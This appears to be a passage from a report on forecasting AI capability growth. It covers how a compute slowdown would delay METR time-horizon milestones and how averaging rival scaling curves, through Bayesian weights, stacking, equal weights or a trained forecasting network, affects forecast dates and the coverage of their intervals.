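A future change in the trend could also be a slowdown. Much of the past improvement came from rapidly growing compute, and that growth may not last. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that developers find better algorithms by spending compute on experiments. A slowdown therefore hurts twice, and in the long run

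growth of horizon = e · (1 + r) · growth of compute

Here, "growth" means the yearly exponential growth rate. The constant e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The constant r measures how much algorithmic progress comes with each increase in experimental compute.

Under the main curve, e is the same at every scale, so the horizon is a power law in compute, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimated e at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include models of several sizes trained in much the same way. At that value, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

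Under the concave curve, each increase in compute helps less than the last:

e = b · C^ρ, with ρ below zero

When ρ is zero, this reduces to the main curve. A negative ρ flattens the curve on log-log axes and, taken literally, implies a ceiling that no amount of compute can exceed.

Both curves fit the 30 data points well. The main curve explains 94.9% of the variance left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, and the concave curve explains 97.2%. The concave curve leaves a little over half as much variance unexplained and needs only one extra constant, so an analyst choosing on fit alone would probably pick it. Whitfill and colleagues treat it as a robustness check. Their data cover only two families of models, and they had to infer many of the horizons from other benchmarks. They also argue that horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which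 is what a constant e would produce.

They then applied both curves to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays a one-week horizon by about two years under the main curve and by seven under the concave curve. The main curve puts a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay is seven years if the model must succeed 80% of the time.

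A small change in the compute required can make such a large difference because the extra compute has to be added after growth has slowed. For example, suppose compute grows tenfold a year for three years, and then each further tenfold increase takes four years.

| | Main curve | Concave curve |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold increases needed for the milestone | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Arrival without a slowdown | Year 3.7 | Year 5.3 |
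| Arrival with the slowdown | Year 5.8 | Year 12.2 |
| Delay | 2.1 years | 6.9 years |

The slowdown widens the disagreement between the two curves from less than two years to more than six. The error bar on e under the main curve would not reflect any of this widening.

Horizons could also grow faster than a power law in effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report strong disagreement over whether they do, which leads to "vastly different predictions". Whitfill and colleagues note that if they do, the main curve in their own paper overstates the delays.

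The 2024 break weakens the case for the main curve, which relies on horizons having grown at a steady rate. If their growth sped up without a matching rise in the growth of compute, the relationship between compute and horizons isn't constant. Faster growth may also mean that models reach some milestones before the slowdown. METR's November 2026 figure was 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach a 40-hour working week around January 2027, at least on tasks that a computer can check. That is before the slowdown, so neither the two-year nor the seven-year delay would apply. They would reach a horizon of one working year in autumn 2028, after OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so that date would still depend on the choice of curve.

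## Averaging over rival curves

Forecasters who can't tell which of several curves is right can average the forecasts from all of them. The idea is older than AI scaling laws. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1987), in *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, proposed research on how to carry doubt about a statistical formula through to the final forecast or decision, mainly by Bayesian methods. Draper (1995) adds that the meaning of a constant depends on the formula it belongs to. In the four-run example, the exponent is 0.05 for the straight line and 0.09 for the curve with a floor, and their average describes neither curve. A forecast of the loss at u = 6 means the same thing whichever curve it comes from, so it makes more sense to average forecasts than constants.

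The usual procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate curves.
2. Fit each one to the same data and work out its full forecast distribution, including noise and doubt about its constants.
3. Give each curve a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Mix the distributions in proportion to the weights.

In symbols, the combined forecast is

p(y) = Σ w_k · p_k(y)

where w_k is the weight of curve k and p_k(y) is the probability that curve k gives to the result y. A computer can do the mixing by picking a curve at random according to the weights, drawing one result from that curve's distribution, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the draws is the 95% interval.

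### A combined date for a 125-year horizon

Moss's four trends for METR's time horizon fit the data about equally well, so they are a natural case for averaging. The table uses the dates for a 125-year horizon from *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Each standard deviation is the width of the published 95% range divided by 3.92, which treats the distribution as normal.

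| Trend | Mean date | Months after December 2029 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2032 | 31 | 7.1 months |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | 0 | 11.2 months |
| Power law | June 2030 | 6 | 12.5 months |

With equal weights, the average date is December 2030. The variance within each of the three curves averages 111 square months, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 10.5 months. The variance between their mean dates is 180 square months, equivalent to a standard deviation of 13.4 months. These variances add up to 291, so the combined standard deviation is 17 months, compared with 7 months for the linear trend alone.

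The combined 95% interval runs from about June 2028 to May 2033, almost five years, compared with 28 months for the linear trend. The combined probability peaks in early 2030, dips in mid-2031, and peaks again in mid-2032, around the linear trend's mean. The published ranges for the two accelerating trends stretch further on the late side than on the early side, which the normal approximation doesn't capture.

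This calculation leaves out Moss's saturating trend, which almost never reaches 125 years. If that trend gets a quarter of the weight, about a quarter of the probability moves to "never", and the mean date is undefined. The forecaster can still give the probability that AI models will have reached the threshold by a given date.

| By the end of | Linear trend alone | Three trends | Four trends |
|---|---|---|---|
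| 2029 | Under 1% | 28% | 21% |
| 2030 | Under 1% | 52% | 39% |
| 2031 | 18% | 70% | 52% |
| 2032 | 78% | 92% | 69% |
| 2033 | 99% | Over 99% | 75% |

A median date also still exists, because only half the probability has to fall before it. Adding the saturating trend moves the median from November 2030 to autumn 2031. But the 95% interval no longer has an upper end, and neither does any other central interval meant to hold more than half the probability.

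### Where the weights come from

Equal weights favor whichever kind of curve appears most often on the forecaster's list. The quadratic and the power law both accelerate, so acceleration gets two-thirds of the probability. Putting half the weight on the linear trend and a quarter on each of the others moves the mean date to May 2031, though the standard deviation stays at about 17 months. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018), in *Model averaging in ecology*, warn that near-duplicates on a list inflate the total weight of the idea they share. They suggest, among other remedies, setting prior weights that allow for the overlap.

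Bayesian model averaging starts from such prior weights and updates them with the data:

w_k = P(D | k) · q_k / Σⱼ P(D | j) · qⱼ

Here q_k is the weight of curve k before seeing the data D. P(D | k) is the probability of the data under that curve, averaged over the plausible values of its constants. The averaging penalises needless constants, because a flexible curve spreads its probability over many data sets that didn't occur. But it also makes the weights depend on what counts as plausible. If an analyst allows a break anywhere within ten decades of compute rather than one decade, the broken curve's weight relative to its rivals can fall about tenfold, even though its best fit is unchanged.

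When the data barely distinguish the curves, the averaged forecast depends mainly on the prior weights. Moss considers someone who believes growth is accelerating but has no preference between the quadratic and the power law. With half the weight on each, the mean date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success is June 2030 for a task of typical difficulty and April 2031 for a random one. The linear trend, which this person has ruled out in advance, gives December 2032 and August 2034.

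Another option is to score each curve on results left out of the fit. If ℓ_k is the logarithm of the probability that curve k gave to those results, the weights are

w_k = e^(ℓ_k) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ)

The exponential turns small differences in score into extreme weights. Moss's four trends differed by at most about 6 points on a score of this kind. Since e⁶ is about 400, two curves 6 points apart would get weights of 99.75% and 0.25%. An average of the linear and quadratic trends would give July 2032 if the linear trend were 6 points ahead, and December 2029 if it were 6 points behind. With 3,000 results, a 6-point lead means the better curve gave each result a probability only about 0.2% higher, in relative terms.

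Averaging over formulas fitted to scaling runs can also put nearly all the weight on one formula. If the errors are independent and normal, the odds between two formulas are the ratio of their typical errors raised to the power of the number of runs. A formula whose errors are 5% smaller is favored by about 170 to 1 after 100 runs, and by 800 million to 1 after 400. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove a general version of this in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* for weights based on AIC and BIC, two common criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra constants. If one candidate is closer to the truth than the rest, its weight approaches 1 exponentially fast as data accumulate, even when every candidate is wrong.

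Bryant and Liu's errors on the 245 Chinchilla runs show how misleading such odds can be. The last column applies the formula above to their published errors. The first row includes an AIC penalty for the new formula's three extra constants.

| Runs used for scoring | Chinchilla formula | Bryant and Liu's formula | Implied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, also used for fitting | 0.018 | 0.014 | About 10^25 to 1 for the new formula |
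| Random fifths, held out in turn | 0.017 | 0.028 | About 10^50 to 1 for Chinchilla's |
| The tenth with the most compute | 0.023 | 0.008 | About 10^11 to 1 for the new formula |

The rounded errors make these odds very rough, but the odds are enormous in every row, and the favoured curve changes from one row to the next. The calculation wrongly treats each run as independent evidence. A formula with the wrong shape errs in the same direction on neighbouring runs, so 245 runs contain far less information than 245 independent ones would. A forecaster who uses score-based weights should at least score the curves on the largest runs, since the curves will be used to extrapolate.

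### Stacking and equal weights

Stacking chooses the weights that make the averaged prediction as accurate as possible on held-out results. Suppose one curve predicts losses that are 2% too high on the held-out runs and another predicts losses 4% too low. Weights based on each curve's own score would go almost entirely to the first. Stacking would give the first curve two-thirds of the weight and the second one-third, and their errors would cancel. If both curves were too high, stacking with weights that can't be negative would keep only the better one. The errors would also have to keep canceling at larger scales, which held-out runs close in scale to the fitted data can't guarantee.

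Dormann and colleagues compared weighting methods in two case studies, with mixed results for stacking. In the first, they simulated 70 data points and averaged 16 overlapping regressions, and repeated this 100 times. The typical error was 1.079 for stacking, 1.077 for AIC weights and 1.110 for equal weights. Several single regressions did as well as the averages.

The second study used six statistical methods to predict where a species of eel lives in New Zealand, with 1,000 records for fitting and 500 for testing. Equal weights beat each method on its own and also beat stacking, which put all its weight on one method. Jackknife averaging, a close relative of stacking, put all its weight on the method that turned out to be the worst of the six.

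Estimated weights are uncertain, and that uncertainty adds to the forecast's error. Dormann and colleagues think the weights are most useful for removing poor candidates, and that equal weights seem to work well for the rest. They report that Draper, among others, also argued for averaging only good candidates. For scaling laws, this suggests dropping any formula that extrapolates badly to held-out runs and weighting the rest equally, since a lab with thirty runs has little hope of estimating finer weights.

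The median of the candidates' predictions was among the most accurate methods in the first study and the best in the second. It also works when a trend never reaches the threshold. For Moss's four trends, "never" counts as the latest date, and the middle two dates are June 2030 and July 2032.

### Learning curves and a network trained on many shapes

AI researchers first used this kind of averaging for learning curves, which show how a network's performance changes during training. In 2015 Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter combined eleven families of curves to extrapolate learning curves, so that a developer could stop unpromising runs early. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), this was the first Bayesian method for the training curves of deep networks. It used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples many possible sets of constants,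 drawing the more probable ones more often.

In the 2025 paper, Lee and colleagues apply the idea to scaling laws without calculating weights for the rival curves. They trained a transformer on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. Some fall smoothly, some fall with one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. For each curve, the network was given the early points and learned to predict the later ones. The best possible prediction in that task is the Bayesian average over every curve that could have produced the early points, so training pushes the network towards that average. Given a real set of runs, the trained network produces a full forecast distribution in one pass.

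The table compares its typical errors, in log terms, with those of two single formulas that Lee and colleagues fitted in the ordinary way.

| Real curves | Network | Broken law | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image tasks | 2.8% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| 44 language tasks | 1.9% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 192 curves from large language models | 2.7% | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| 16 double-descent curves | 3.4% | 4.7% | 11.4% |

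An older network of the same type, which Adriaensen and colleagues had built for learning curves, came close to the new network on the large set of language-model curves, with an error of 2.9%. But on the language-model losses in the benchmark that Caballero and colleagues also used, the new network was less accurate than the power law with a floor, with an error of 0.13% against 0.10%. Lee and colleagues suspect that training on complicated shapes made the network less accurate on such simple curves.

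They also retrained the network on shorter lists of shapes, which tests the value of a long list more directly. With a single family of falling curves, the error on the image tasks was 6.4% or 5.0%, depending on the family. With both families, it was 3.8%. Adding breaks reduced it to 3.2%, and adding rises to 2.8%. But on the language tasks, allowing rises increased the error from 1.5% to 1.9%.

Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often results fell inside the corresponding intervals. Lee and colleagues measured the average squared gap between the two, where zero is perfect. The network scored 0.051 on the image tasks, 0.115 on the language tasks, 0.062 on the large language-model set and 0.083 on double descent. It had the best score on every set except the image tasks, where a Bayesian fit of one older formula scored 0.038.

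Although the network's scores were the best, their square roots still put the typical gap between stated and observed frequency at 23 to 34 percentage points, if all confidence levels count equally. Part of that gap could be chance if Lee and colleagues calculated it separately for each curve, since many curves have few points. Even so, the scores give no reason to assume that the network's 90% intervals contain 90% of results.

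Lee and colleagues also chose not to train the network to predict new breaks after a falling segment. When an artificial curve fell in several segments, they always showed the network part of the last one. They considered later breaks too hard to predict and thought that including them would make the forecasts excessively uncertain. The network therefore learned to extrapolate after a visible break, but not how often a falling trend breaks later. In one double-descent example, it was given only the first fall and did not predict the rise that followed. For a lab whose loss has fallen steadily so far, the network's interval omits much the same risk as the interval from a single power law.

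Lee and colleagues adjusted the artificial curves by hand to resemble real ones from various fields. That is a reasonable way to build a prior, but if the real curves included those used for testing, the reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

### Coverage of averaged forecasts

An average can have a wider or narrower interval than its candidates, depending on what the forecaster assumes. Averaging two unbiased predictions with equal variance and independent errors halves the variance, but mixing their forecast distributions does not. Rival curves fitted to the same runs have errors that are far from independent, because an error in the largest run affects them all, so the narrower interval is usually wrong for scaling forecasts.

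Dormann and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation. They averaged four linear regressions with equal weights and counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Variance of the average, assuming it has no bias | 79.2% |
| A formula that assumes fully correlated errors and adds the disagreement between candidates | 89.4% |
| Mixture of the four distributions | 90.5% |
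| One regression containing all the terms | 94.1% |

The mixture's interval missed almost twice as often as it should have, even in this simple setting. The most reliable interval came from a single large regression that included the others as special cases.

When one scaling formula contains another, a lab can fit the more general one instead of averaging the two. Videau and colleagues' formula becomes Chinchilla's when its extra constant k equals 1, so a lab can fit k and let uncertainty about its value widen the interval. This works if the runs constrain k, but not for a break in the curve beyond the largest run, where the interval becomes enormous, or for curves with no sensible common formula.

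Qu and colleagues use conformal prediction to calibrate the average on its own past errors, and they don't need any candidate curve to be right. The weights can come from any method, because the past errors include any error that poor weights add.

The simulation fitted 16 regressions, all misspecified, to 150 observations. Coverage of the 90% intervals was close to or above 90% with each of six weighting methods. Coverage was also adequate on two real data sets. Estimated weights gave more accurate predictions of house prices in Taipei, but equal weights gave more accurate predictions of stock-market returns.

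As with other conformal intervals, the guarantee requires exchangeable data or, for time series, a stationary process, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A forecast for a much larger AI model satisfies neither condition, even when it averages several curves. A lab can still use the method to check an averaged forecast over short extrapolations if it sets aside the largest runs before fitting the curves or choosing the weights.

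### Curves missing from the list

Bayesian weights add up to 1 whether or not the true curve is on the list. Each weight is the probability that a curve is right, assuming one of them is. That is a large assumption for scaling laws, because every formula so far has failed on some set of runs. Supporters of averaging can reply that a forecast can be useful even if none of the curves is true. If some curves are too high and others too low, the average may be more accurate than any of them. Dormann and colleagues looked at 180 published studies and found that averaging generally reduced prediction error.

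The reply fails when all the candidate curves are wrong in the same direction. All of Moss's trends rely on the same conversion from human time to difficulty, applied far beyond the longest tasks in the data. If that conversion overstates the difficulty of a 125-year horizon, all the dates are too late, and no weighting can correct them. Likewise, no smooth curve fitted to the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2024 contained the jump that came with reasoning models a month later, so an average of such curves couldn't have contained it either.

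Forecasters can reduce this risk by choosing candidates that disagree about something important, such as whether growth levels off or whether a break is coming. They can also reserve some weight for "none of the above". Suppose a forecaster in the 125-year example gives that option a weight of 20% and a distribution centred on the same date, with a standard deviation of five years. The combined standard deviation rises from 17 months to 31, and about three-quarters of the variance comes from an option whose weight and spread were invented. Inventing these numbers may still be better than giving the option zero weight, as the standard calculation does, but the forecaster should publish them so that readers can substitute their own.

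More data may not settle the weights in time, either. Rival curves often nearly match on past results and diverge only where there are no results yet, so a good fit is weak evidence about the part of the forecast that matters. Scoring the curves on distant held-out results helps, but there are few such results, and developers may have been building AI models differently at the time.

An average can also hide information that a planner needs. Dormann and colleagues describe a study of rainfall projections in which every climate simulation predicted large changes, but in different regions. Averaging cancelled out the changes and gave the impression that little would happen. They recommend publishing an interval with every averaged prediction and, where possible, the separate predictions too. In the 125-year example, the average date of December 2030 falls six months before the start of the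 linear trend's 95% range. A planner who sees the separate dates can prepare for both an early and a late arrival, and can watch for results that would distinguish them.
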